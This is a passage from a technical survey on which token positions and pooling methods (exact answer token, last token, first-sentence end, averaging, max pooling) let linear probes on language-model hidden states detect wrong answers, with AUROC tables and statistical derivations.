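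The most direct control is to calculate the AUROC separately for each answer. Among the 400 "yes" responses in the example, half are right and half are wrong. The word-reading probe gives them all the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe with useful information about the questions would do better. If the answer token still beat the last token within each answer, the advantage could not come from the choice of word. For NLI and IMDB, this test would need only the existing responses and labels.

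Few responses to open questions share an answer, so the natural control is a classifier that sees only the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a related test on logic problems, where a model judges whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A probe on the model's hidden states scored 0.962. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817. Without the premises, the score was 0.933 when the false conclusion was a negation, but only 0.592 when it swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. Restoring the premises raised the score for swapped roles to 0.915. The wording of an answer can therefore explain almost all of a probe's success on one type of error and very little on another.

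Another test is to train a probe to predict the answer itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions, using hidden states from before the model stated its answer. On pairs of responses that ended in different options for the same question, the probe matched each response's own option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A correctness probe at that early position therefore probably isn't just reading the model's choice. At the exact answer token, a probe could very likely predict the choice.

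The end-of-question token needs its own control, since a question's wording can suggest how hard the question is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a baseline logistic regression on prompt features such as year, subject area, length and keywords. It counts only the accuracy a probe adds to this baseline, and notes that most probing studies omit it.

A direction can score highly on a small set of similar texts even if it has nothing to do with the property under study. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, compared 62 claims in which a model copied an altered year from a text with 108 in which it restored the true year. At the last layer, 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. The ten-dataset comparison uses much larger test sets, but size doesn't by itself remove this risk if right and wrong answers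 differ in some simple way.

### What the published audits cover

No published study appears to have repeated the ten-dataset comparison with uniform extraction and a control for the answer's identity. The closest is *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which chooses tokens and layers in the same way but uses different models and logic problems.

In that audit, replacing a keyword rule with two language models as judges cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the keyword labels, ten features of the visible text scored 0.870 and the probe scored 0.856. With the judges' labels, the text features scored 12 to 13 points higher than the probe on a 4-billion-parameter model. The models that wrote the answers often failed by producing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. A wrong name in a trivia answer usually looks like a right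 one, so text features would probably do worse on trivia.

Lu tested whether a correctness probe at the answer token detects correctness or the model's own opinion of its answer. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong response and asked the model separately whether each was correct. Where the model's opinion was confidently mistaken, directions fitted only to correctness labels tended to rank the wrong answers it endorsed above the right answers it rejected. This happened in all eight tests across mathematics and film questions, with AUROCs for the reversed order between 0.567 and 0.874.

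Lu also tested multiple-choice questions, where directions based on the model's opinion transferred better than directions based on correctness. To check that the answer letters didn't cause this difference, Lu gave each letter its own baseline in a regression, and the difference remained in 15 of 16 tests. The study covers selected cases of disagreement, so it doesn't show how often probes fail on ordinary responses, and Lu read only one token position. The results suggest that a probe at the answer token may miss errors that the model is confident about.

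### Answers that the model repeats, revises or reaches after long reasoning

All these methods assume that a response contains one answer, but a response can give two, as in "The capital is Hartford. Actually, it is New Haven." A plain string search for the reference answer, "Hartford", would mark that name and count the response as correct. An extractor could reasonably return either name. Exact answer tokens are defined without regard to the text after them, which favours the first name, but the hidden state at that name can't reflect the later switch to New Haven.

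Written-out calculations cause similar problems. One question in the Math dataset says that Joy has 30 pencils, Colleen has 50 and each pencil costs $4, then asks how much more Colleen paid. The correct answer is $80. If a response first adds up all the pencils to get 80 and then finishes with a wrong amount, it still contains "80". A simple search would label the response correct, and the probe would read the pencil count instead of the final answer. The manual check by Orgad and colleagues suggests that mislabelling was rare in their data, but the risk grows as responses include more working.

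Later studies of reasoning models give some idea of how large these problems can be. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, switching to the first final answer in each response changed 77 of 1,745 labels, or about 4%. In one set of 2,396 responses, the program could not identify an answer in 22.7%, and 26.5% had reached the length limit. Dropping the responses with no identified answer would change the sample far more than a failure rate of 1 to 5% would.

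*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found correct answers that the stored labels marked as wrong, for example because the model wrote "true" when the reference was "yes". In one of its evaluations, a simple rule based on length outscored both probes in all 20 runs, so the paper also tested a probe after removing the effects of response length, answer length, difficulty, problem source and whether the answer was a number.

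### The cost of finding the answer

Running a probe takes almost no compute, but extracting the answer can require another language model call, and sometimes several attempts. In each call, the model reads the instructions, the examples, the question and the whole response. Orgad and colleagues aimed to detect errors without an additional language model, but they used one as the extractor for three of their four models. Using each model as its own extractor would avoid the second model but still require the extra call. Orgad and colleagues also suggest training a smaller system just to find answers.

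A fair comparison should also consider other uses of the extra call that extraction needs, such as asking the model whether its answer is true. On TriviaQA, asking gives AUROCs of 0.74 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.73 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the score uses the exact answer. A probe at the answer token does better for both models, so extraction is the better use of the call. For the Llama model, however, this probe's AUROC is only 0.02 higher than that of a probe at the last token, which needs no extra call.

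Developers can avoid the call by requiring a fixed answer format, which makes the answer easy to locate but restricts how the model can respond. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* instead proposes reading the end of the first sentence. This allows free responses but doesn't suit a model that reasons before answering.

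## The final token of a finished statement and of a free-running answer

How well the last token works depends largely on how much text separates it from the answer. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada." the deciding word comes right before the full stop. In a free response, the last token can be twenty tokens past the answer, in the middle of an unrelated sentence. The last token is a good readout in most studies of short statements, but it is much less reliable when models write freely.

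### Why researchers read the full stop

Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop after a patching experiment, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the hidden states. Then they reran the false version many times, each time replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from the true version. After each swap they measured

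log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

A large increase means that the swapped state carries information the model uses for its verdict.

Swaps had a large effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the swapped-in hidden states probably just encode that the city is Toronto. The second was the end of the prompt, where the model is about to give its verdict and the hidden states already translate directly into words such as "true". The third was the statement's last word and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model stores the truth of the whole statement there, and they trained their probes on the full stop at layer 15.

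This experiment gives no reason to prefer the full stop over the word before it. "Canada" is the statement's exact answer token, and the full stop comes right after it. Reading the end of such a statement is therefore nearly the same as reading the exact answer, so good results there are only weak evidence about the last token of a long response.

A swap at the full stop also replaces everything else stored there, including any trace of the city's name. For a more selective test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then shifted hidden states along each probe's direction while the model judged Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident that false statements were true as it was for true statements, or the reverse. The direction between the average hidden states of true and false statements scored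 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. The model evidently uses truth information near the end of the statement, but a probe can classify statements accurately from that position without finding the direction the model relies on. Marks and Tegmark shifted the last word and the full stop together, so this test doesn't separate the two positions either.

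The construction of the data rules out two simpler explanations, that the probe recognises particular countries and that the full stop encodes how surprising the previous word was. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so recognising "China" doesn't help a probe. Recognising the answer could help on several of the ten datasets that Orgad and colleagues used. Surprise is a poor guide to truth in the negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. Truth and probability correlate at −0.63 across the negated city statements, and probes that had learned to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on data of this kind.

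The role of the full stop varies between models. In LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, it carried information about the whole statement for both cities and translations, while in LLaMA-2 70B it did so for cities but not for translations.

### A probe that learns which tokens to use

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to reading the full stop by default. They argue that a signal from several tokens earlier may not persist to the end of the sentence, so the probe should find the best position itself.

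Their probe, sAwMIL, uses multiple instance learning, in which only whole statements are labeled. Training starts with a linear classifier that uses every token but has to classify only a few tokens in each positive statement as positive. The method then keeps the highest-scoring tokens, as long as they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." Finally, it trains an ordinary linear classifier to separate the kept tokens from all the others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, such as claims about invented towns, and combine the three scores.

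They tested 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. Their main comparison is with a last-token probe based on class averages. This comparison changes the number of classes, the training method and the tokens all at once, so it can't show how much the choice of tokens matters. In a more useful supplementary test, a three-class linear classifier trained only on last tokens did about as well as sAwMIL when both read the last token. It did worse when it had to score all the tokens of a statement, and it generalised less well to other datasets.

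For these statements, then, the full stop seems to carry enough information. The last-token classifier's direction works poorly at other tokens, which is unsurprising because it was trained only on the final tokens of finished claims. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the class-average probe gave high scores to sentence fragments and to nonsense such as "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku". A heat map that applies a full-stop probe to every word could therefore be misleading.

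Their data are also a weak test of their objection, because the words that complete the claim nearly always come at the end of the sentence. The tokens sAwMIL keeps are therefore already close to the full stop. Statements with the deciding word in the middle would better show whether the signal fades before the end.

### The punctuation mark and the words before it

A probe that reads punctuation might give different results for different marks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, as part of a study of prompts. They compared probes on a bare statement, which ends with a full stop, with probes on a version that begins "Is the following correct?" and ends with the colon in "Answer:". The change in punctuation could have explained any difference between the probes.

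As a control, the researchers replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop and trained new probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions for the colon and the full stop were very similar, especially in the later layers, where truth is easiest to read. Both differed from the direction for the bare statement by almost the same amount. When they removed "Answer" but kept the opening question, the direction was again close to that of the bare statement.

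The word before the mark therefore matters much more than the mark itself, probably because "Answer" brings the model to the point of giving a verdict, as at the end of the prompts that Marks and Tegmark used. For simple facts, the directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles in some layers. Two probes that both read "the last token" after the same statement can therefore rely on different information.

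Poulis and colleagues read only final tokens, so their control compares punctuation marks, not positions within a sentence. Their probes separated true from false statements about a single city almost perfectly, but the AUROC was 0.82 for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. Without readings at other tokens, these results can't show whether the model is bad at counting or whether the result of its count is easier to read at another token.

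### One-sentence answers from a chat model

The last token of a model's own answer can also be a good one to probe if the model stops promptly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered yes-or-no questions in one short sentence. It answered truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely when the prompt gave it a role such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe trained on simple true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.628 at the final token of the statement and 0.900 at the end-of-turn token, the marker that closes the model's message.

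In that test, a probe could identify the false answers from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same role prompt. The AUROC was 0.607 at the statement's final token and 0.898 at the marker, so the difference between prompts doesn't explain the gain. Von Klinski and colleagues prefer the marker because it is identical in every response and has little meaning of its own.

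Reading the marker isn't reliably better in other models. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe that read the marker and was trained on chat-formatted text scored 0.735, compared with 0.840 for the original probe. Chat formatting made almost no difference to this score on Llama, which suggests that reading the marker caused the drop on Gemma, but the researchers didn't test the two changes separately on Gemma.

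Reading a better token position also doesn't fix a probe that has learned the wrong property. In another test on Llama, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The AUROC at the marker was 0.164, far below the chance level of 0.5.

### Responses that continue after the answer

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* examines the opposite case, where the model keeps writing. The researchers told models to answer as briefly as possible, and they cut off every answer after 30 tokens. They used TriviaQA, HotpotQA and three datasets that supply a passage to answer from (CoQA, SQuAD and PsiloQA). For each dataset, they trained a small neural network on the hidden states from one layer, either at the last generated token or at the end of the first sentence.

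A simple program finds the end of the first sentence by looking for the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an ellipsis, an abbreviation or a person's initials.

The examples show three ways the later text can interfere. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with "No." and ended with "So the answer is yes". When asked when the author of a series of vampire novels was born, it gave a date for Anne Rice and then began to describe the books. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, it named the Ozark Mountains and repeated this until it reached the limit. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered each question in one sentence and stopped.

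Each cell gives the probe's AUROC at the last generated token, then at the end of the first sentence.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.671 / 0.858 | 0.847 / 0.850 |
| SQuAD | 0.638 / 0.890 | 0.868 / 0.877 |
| HotpotQA | 0.781 / 0.829 | 0.798 / 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 / 0.878 | 0.850 / 0.881 |
| PsiloQA | 0.786 / 0.921 | 0.903 / 0.921 |
| Average | 0.725 / 0.875 | 0.853 / 0.869 |

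Reading the end of the first sentence instead of the last token raises the average by 0.150 for Llama and 0.016 for Mistral. Mistral gains little because it usually stops soon after its first sentence, so the two positions are close together. Llama often continues to the 30-token limit. Mistral's average is 0.13 higher than Llama's at the last token, but Llama is slightly ahead at the end of the first sentence. Almost all of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from the choice of token.

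The gains don't depend on the paper's automatic rule for choosing a layer. Choosing the layer by validation loss gives the same Llama averages, 0.725 and 0.875. Other Llama models also improved, but by less: the 8B base model from 0.790 to 0.858, the 3B model from 0.754 to 0.834 and the 1B model from 0.706 to 0.786.

Cutting the text after the first sentence also helped six other detectors. The table gives their average AUROC on full and shortened answers.

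| Detector | Basis of the score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | likelihood of sampled answers | 0.582 / 0.764 | 0.674 / 0.756 |
| Length-normalised entropy | the same, adjusted for length | 0.577 / 0.709 | 0.615 / 0.648 |
| Semantic entropy | whether sampled answers agree in meaning | 0.531 / 0.749 | 0.656 / 0.658 |
| Lexical similarity | overlap in wording | 0.620 / 0.819 | 0.690 / 0.739 |
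| Local intrinsic dimension | local geometry of hidden states | 0.530 / 0.584 | 0.558 / 0.563 |
| EigenScore | covariance of hidden states | 0.550 / 0.776 | 0.714 / 0.740 |

Every average rises, but on Mistral the AUROC falls in five of the 35 combinations of detector and dataset (counting the probe as a detector), each time by less than 0.02.

The first four detectors in the table don't use hidden states, so the extra text causes problems beyond its effect on the last token. A change in the labels may also explain part of the gain. In the Derrickson example, the opening "No." is wrong and the final "yes" is right, so the correct label depends on how much of the response the judge reads. The paper doesn't say whether the judge relabelled the shortened answers. If it did, every detector could have improved partly because the new labels matched the text better.

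### The effect of the 30-token limit

The limit caused some of the trouble at the last token by cutting answers off mid-sentence. Llama's answer about the vampire novels ends with "series", and its answer about the radio station ends with "of". A hidden state at such a token mainly helps the model predict the next word. The token also differs from response to response, whereas the first sentence nearly always ends with a full stop.

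Moving the probe to the end of the first sentence therefore removes the later text, replaces an unfinished sentence with a finished one and gives the probe the same kind of token each time. The experiment can't show how much each change contributes. With a higher limit, Llama could finish its sentences, and its last token would usually be punctuation or an end marker. Probing the last token might then work considerably better, even if the response still contained irrelevant text.

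The gain of 0.150 is therefore probably too high an estimate for chat systems that let the model finish. Mistral's gain of 0.016 isn't a good estimate for them either, because those answers usually contain only one sentence. Neither result covers a response of several paragraphs that ends normally.

The researchers also measured how well the hidden states of correct and wrong answers separate without a trained probe. Fisher separation, which is the variance between the two classes divided by the variance within them, increased on all five datasets for Llama. The silhouette score compares each answer's distance from its own class with its distance from the other class. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the classes overlap.

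| Dataset | Silhouette at the last token | Silhouette at the end of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | −0.0007 | 0.0324 |
| SQuAD | 0.0006 | 0.0973 |
| HotpotQA | −0.0001 | −0.0011 |
| TriviaQA | 0.0059 | 0.1006 |
| PsiloQA | 0.0118 | 0.2605 |

The paper states that both measures improve on every dataset, but the silhouette score falls slightly on HotpotQA, where Llama's probe also gains least. HotpotQA questions need several facts, so the first sentence may determine the answer less often, as in the Derrickson example. A probe can still be useful when the silhouette score is near 0, because the score weights thousands of features equally and a probe can concentrate on a few. The probe still reaches 0.829 on HotpotQA.

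### How much of the exact-answer advantage comes from a bad last token

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* tests the end of the first sentence, and Orgad and colleagues tested the exact answer tokens. Neither study tests both, so neither can show whether the two positions work equally well. The studies share two datasets and use similar instruct models. The table gives the AUROC at the last generated token, then at each study's better position.

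| Dataset and model | Orgad and colleagues: last / exact answer | *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*: last / end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B Instruct | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.88 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 8B Instruct | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.83 |

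The studies use different prompts, probes and Llama versions, so small differences between their results mean little. But the better positions all score between 0.82 and 0.88, while the last token ranges from 0.71 to 0.85. On TriviaQA, Mistral shows the large gain in one study and Llama does in the other. The size of the gain seems to depend more on how poorly the last token scores in a particular setup than on any special property of the model's answer tokens.

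The ten-dataset comparison supports the same conclusion. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, about 92% of the average drop in probe score between the exact answer and the last generated token occurs after the first token following the answer. On base Llama-3-8B, about 84% does. If a response ended immediately after its answer, reading the last token would probably lower the score by only 0.01 or 0.02 on average, although on a few datasets the score drops much more within a single token.

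On SQuAD, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improves by 0.25 just from moving to the end of the first sentence. Even a gain as large as the 0.32 on Winobias can therefore occur without a special signal at the answer.

These figures show where the loss occurs, but not why. The final token may be a poor one to read, but that can't be the whole explanation, because reading the token before it helped much only for base Mistral-7B. The signal might also fade as the model moves on to other content, or it might remain in the hidden state but become harder for a linear probe to separate from everything else. If it does remain, a probe with more training data or a less restrictive form might recover some of the loss without having to locate the answer.

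## When averaging weakens the signal and when it helps: a calculation

Averaging over the whole response avoids having to locate the answer, but it mixes the answer tokens with all the others. Whether averaging helps depends mainly on how many tokens carry information about the error. A simple model with normally distributed scores shows when it does.

### One informative token among twenty

Suppose a linear probe scores each of the T tokens in a response, with higher scores for suspected errors. When the answer is correct, the scores are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the answer is wrong, the scores of s informative tokens rise by d and nothing else changes.

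If the probe reads one informative token, wrong responses score d higher than correct ones on average. The gap between a random wrong response and a random correct one is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add. AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Averaging all T scores reduces the shift to s·d/T, since only s tokens contribute to it, and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√T. The separation, which is the shift divided by the standard deviation, becomes

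(s·d/T) / (1/√T) = s·d/√T,

and this replaces d in the formula for AUROC. The same expression appears in research on vision. Kingdom, Baldwin and Schmidtmann (2015), in *Modeling probability and additive summation for detection across multiple mechanisms*, use it for an observer who adds up many visual channels when only some of them contain the stimulus.

If one token in a 20-token response shifts by 2, reading that token gives an AUROC of Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The average has a separation of 2/√20 = 0.45, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. If all 20 tokens shift by 0.5 instead, the average has a separation of 2.24 and an AUROC of 0.94, while any single token gives 0.64.

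### The break-even point

The average beats a single informative token when s·d/√T is greater than d. The signal strength d cancels out, so averaging is better whenever s, the number of informative tokens, is greater than √T. With 20 tokens, √T is 4.47, so averaging is better when at least five are informative.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) reports mean response lengths of 6 to 35 tokens for short factual questions. At those lengths, averaging needs three to six informative tokens to help, and a name such as "Hartford" may provide only two. The paper's longest set of detailed answers averages 983 tokens per answer, so averaging needs 32. But a long answer can contain several errors, so s may grow too.

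This comparison assumes that the researcher knows where an informative token is. A probe that reads an uninformative token scores 0.50, so even a diluted average does better than a badly chosen token. If the researcher knows where all the informative tokens are, the best choice in this model is to average only those tokens, which gives a separation of d√s.

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, proved a version of this result for vectors instead of scores. In their model, every token contains random noise, and R of the L tokens in each positive example also contain a fixed signal vector of strength θ, at varying positions. For long sequences, the best linear classifier on the averaged vector separates the classes by θR/√L, which is the same formula in different notation.

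Averaging also makes the direction harder to learn. Barnfield and colleagues calculated how well a classifier's weights line up with the true signal after one step of training on averaged tokens. For a signal of strength 2, equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and twice as many examples as vector dimensions, their formulas give a cosine similarity of 0.82 when each example is a single token and 0.30 when the signal is in one token out of 20. Further training would improve both figures, but the signal in the averaged data is much weaker to begin with.

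### When the noise is shared between tokens

The factor of √T assumes that noise is independent across tokens, but hidden states in the same text are far from independent. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the similarity of hidden states at different distances in models including Gemma 2 9B. The similarity decayed slowly with distance, and more slowly in deeper layers. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's hidden state. Neither study measured the noise in a correctness probe's score, and some of what the hidden states share could be the signal itself. Even so, assuming independence clearly favors averaging.

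Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring tokens, and the correlation halves with each further step. For 20 tokens, the variance of the average is then 2.8 times as large as with independent noise. At least eight tokens must be informative, instead of five, for the average to separate the classes better than a single informative token. When all 20 tokens shift by 0.5, the average's AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.83, while a single token still gives 0.64.

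Noise that the whole response shares, perhaps because of its topic, is worse. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.5, the average in the same example reaches only 0.69. Longer responses barely help, because the shared noise never averages out. Kingdom and colleagues point out that adding tokens gives no improvement when the noise is perfectly correlated.

Shared noise can help when the position of the informative token is known, because the other tokens' scores can then be used to estimate the noise and subtract it. If one token's score out of 20 shifts by 2 and all pairs of scores have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting the average of the other 19 scores from the informative one raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.97. A plain average doesn't remove the shared noise in this way because it adds the other scores.

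### When later tokens copy the signal

The model so far also treats uninformative tokens as fixed, but attention lets information from the answer reach every later token. Suppose the answer is token 5 of 20 and shifts by 2, and each of the 15 later tokens shifts by a quarter as much. If the later tokens have independent noise, the average has a separation of 2.12 and an AUROC of 0.93, just above the 0.92 for the answer token alone.

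That calculation treats each later token as an independent measurement, but a copy of the answer token's signal would also include its noise. If each later score is a quarter of the answer token's score plus independent noise, the average gives only 0.85. Stronger copies would bring it closer to 0.92 but never above, because the later tokens contain no information about the error that the answer token lacks. Including later tokens in the average can help only if the model computes something new at them, for example by comparing the answer with the question again.

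Copying could also make the last token a good one to read. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this as the reason for reading the last token of a reasoning step. At best, that token would hold the ideal combination of the informative tokens, with a separation of d√s. The lower scores at the last generated token in the ten-dataset comparison suggest that the separation is usually smaller.

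### Chance peaks under a maximum

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution without having to locate the answer. But any uninformative token can produce the highest score by chance. Among 20 tokens of pure noise, the highest score averages 1.87, nearly as high as an informative token that shifts by 2. Among 200 such noise tokens, it averages 2.75.

Kingdom and colleagues derive a formula for this case too. With one informative token, it simplifies to

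AUROC = A + (1 − A)·(T − 1)/(2T − 1),

where A is the chance that the informative token has the highest score among all 2T tokens of a wrong and a correct response. If some other token has the highest score, it is one of 2T − 1 noise tokens, of which T − 1 belong to the wrong response. For T = 20 and d = 2, A is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.72.

The table gives the AUROC of each readout with independent noise.

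| Informative tokens | One informative token | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20, shift of 2 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 20, shift of 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 20 of 20, shift of 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 1 of 200, shift of 2 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Taking the maximum beats averaging when the signal is concentrated, but it still does much worse than a probe that reads the right token. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) finds a similar ranking when it measures the squared distance between the pooled vector and the informative vectors. By that measure, averaging is optimal when every vector is informative. Max pooling is optimal only when a single vector is informative and has the highest value in every dimension, a condition that real hidden states are unlikely to meet.

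A strong enough signal does exceed the chance peaks. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, show that a test based on the maximum can find one shifted position among p if the shift is of order √(2 log p). This value grows very slowly, from about 2.4 for 20 positions to 3.3 for 200. For an average to find a single shifted token, the shift must grow in proportion to √T, which is 14 for 200 tokens.

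High scores that occur by chance cause more trouble when responses differ in length. If a wrong response has 20 tokens, one of which has its score shifted by 2, its highest score beats that of a correct 200-token response only 30% of the time. The average ranks the same pair correctly 67% of the time. A detector that uses the maximum could therefore flag long responses because they are long. Kramár and colleagues found a related problem in probes for harmful content: an attention probe with softmax weights raised too many alarms on long contexts. They replaced the weighted average with the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scoring vectors. This prevents dilution, but with independent noise the highest score would still rise with length.

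The problem is smaller if the features are almost always zero. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a large set of features with only a few active at once, and takes each feature's maximum over the response. The paper proves that the information in this maximum grows in proportion to response length if the length times the feature's firing rate is much less than 1.

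Beyond that range, the benefit can reverse. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens in correct responses and 3% in wrong ones. In 20 tokens, it fires at least once in 18% of correct responses and 46% of wrong ones. In 200 tokens, the figures are 87% and nearly 100%, so whether it fired at all barely distinguishes the two. An average would still reflect the difference between firing about twice in a correct response and six times in a wrong one.

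### What Theorem 3 of Fujikawa and Sato proves

Fujikawa and Sato apply the dilution argument to training. Their detector uses a shared layer to turn each token's hidden state h_i into a list of features, u_i = ReLU(Wᵀh_i), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. It takes each feature's highest value over the response and adds these values, weighted by w, to get one score, z. The mean-pooling version uses each feature's average instead of its highest value.

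The theorem rests on a sparse-signal assumption. For each feature, only certain tokens in a wrong response are informative, and at every other token the feature is exactly 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient. At the informative tokens, the feature's value and the length of the hidden state vector stay between fixed positive limits. If T is the number of tokens and s is the largest number of informative tokens for any one feature, then for every wrong response

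‖∇z_max‖² / ‖∇z_mean‖² = Ω((T/s)²).

The gradient ∇z lists how much the score changes with a small change in each weight in W and w. ‖∇z‖² is the sum of the squares of those numbers, so it measures how strongly training on this response can move its score. The symbol Ω means that the ratio is at least a constant times (T/s)², where the constant depends on the limits in the assumption.

The proof compares how the gradient reaches the tokens under max and mean pooling. With max pooling, each feature's gradient passes at full strength through the token with the highest value. Mean pooling multiplies each token's contribution by 1/T, and at most s tokens contribute, so the gradient is only of order s/T as large. Squaring the gradients gives a ratio of order (T/s)² in favor of max pooling. For 20 tokens with one informative token per feature, the ratio is exactly 400. With five informative tokens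 it is of order 16, and with all 20 informative, the bound shows no advantage for max pooling.

A second theorem in the same paper connects gradients to learning. The margin m of a response is its score, with the sign flipped for correct answers so that a positive margin always means a correct classification. After a small training step of size η on one response, that response's margin grows by about

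η·‖∇z‖² / (1 + e^m).

If both versions of the detector start with the same margin, the one with the larger gradient gains more. But this holds for an update computed from that response alone. Real training combines updates from many responses, and a step that helps one can hurt another. Fujikawa and Sato therefore state that the gradient comparison doesn't establish that a shared model would train faster. They also note that larger margins alone don't imply a higher AUROC, since margins depend on the scale of the scores.

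A large gradient ratio may mean little for accuracy. Suppose every response, correct or wrong, has 20 tokens and no feature is active at more than one of them. Each averaged feature is then one twentieth of its maximum. Multiplying the weights w on the averaged features by 20 gives the two detectors identical scores and therefore identical AUROCs, despite the gradient ratio of 400. In the earlier calculation, averaging lowered the AUROC to 0.62 because the other 19 tokens added noise. Here they add none because the feature is inactive at those tokens.

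The optimiser also matters. Fujikawa and Sato trained both versions with Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a constant difference in gradient size between the two. Max pooling achieved higher AUROCs than mean pooling in their main experiments, but noise at uninformative tokens could explain this at least as well as small gradients.

The theorem also covers only wrong responses, but AUROC depends just as much on the scores of correct responses. A chance peak in any feature can raise the maximum in those responses too.

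## Experiments with averages, maxima and learned token selection

Several studies have compared the last token with an average or a maximum over the response, or with a detector that learns which tokens to use. Averaging usually works better than the last token on long answers and on short answers that smaller models write themselves, but it does worse on ready-made answers. Taking the maximum works even better if the detector first learns suitable features. None of these experiments includes a probe at the exact answer tokens.

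### Short answers from three models

Fujikawa and Sato, whose gradient theorem supports taking the maximum, ran the broadest comparison. They tested base Llama-3.1-8B and the instruct models Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.3-70B on questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. They gave the models no supporting passages and prompted them to answer in a single complete sentence.

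GPT-5 mini labelled the answers by comparing them with the references. If it judged an answer wrong, it checked again from its own knowledge, and Fujikawa and Sato dropped the answer if the second verdict was "correct". This removed about 3% of the TriviaQA answers but 18% to 25% of the SQuAD answers.

The last-token baseline follows the linear probe of Orgad and colleagues. The two pooling detectors are the small neural networks compared in the theorem, with 256 features per token. Each detector used the layer that did best on validation data. The cells below give the AUROC for the last token, mean pooling and max pooling, in that order.

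| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.879 / 0.897 / 0.924 | 0.902 / 0.924 / 0.936 | 0.934 / 0.911 / 0.937 |
| SQuAD | 0.779 / 0.815 / 0.827 | 0.810 / 0.854 / 0.871 | 0.863 / 0.857 / 0.880 |
| Natural Questions | 0.766 / 0.789 / 0.815 | 0.802 / 0.846 / 0.867 | 0.871 / 0.870 / 0.897 |
| BioASQ | 0.872 / 0.885 / 0.899 | 0.882 / 0.902 / 0.913 | 0.888 / 0.877 / 0.884 |
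| Mean answer length | 9 to 19 tokens | 6 to 16 tokens | 25 to 35 tokens |

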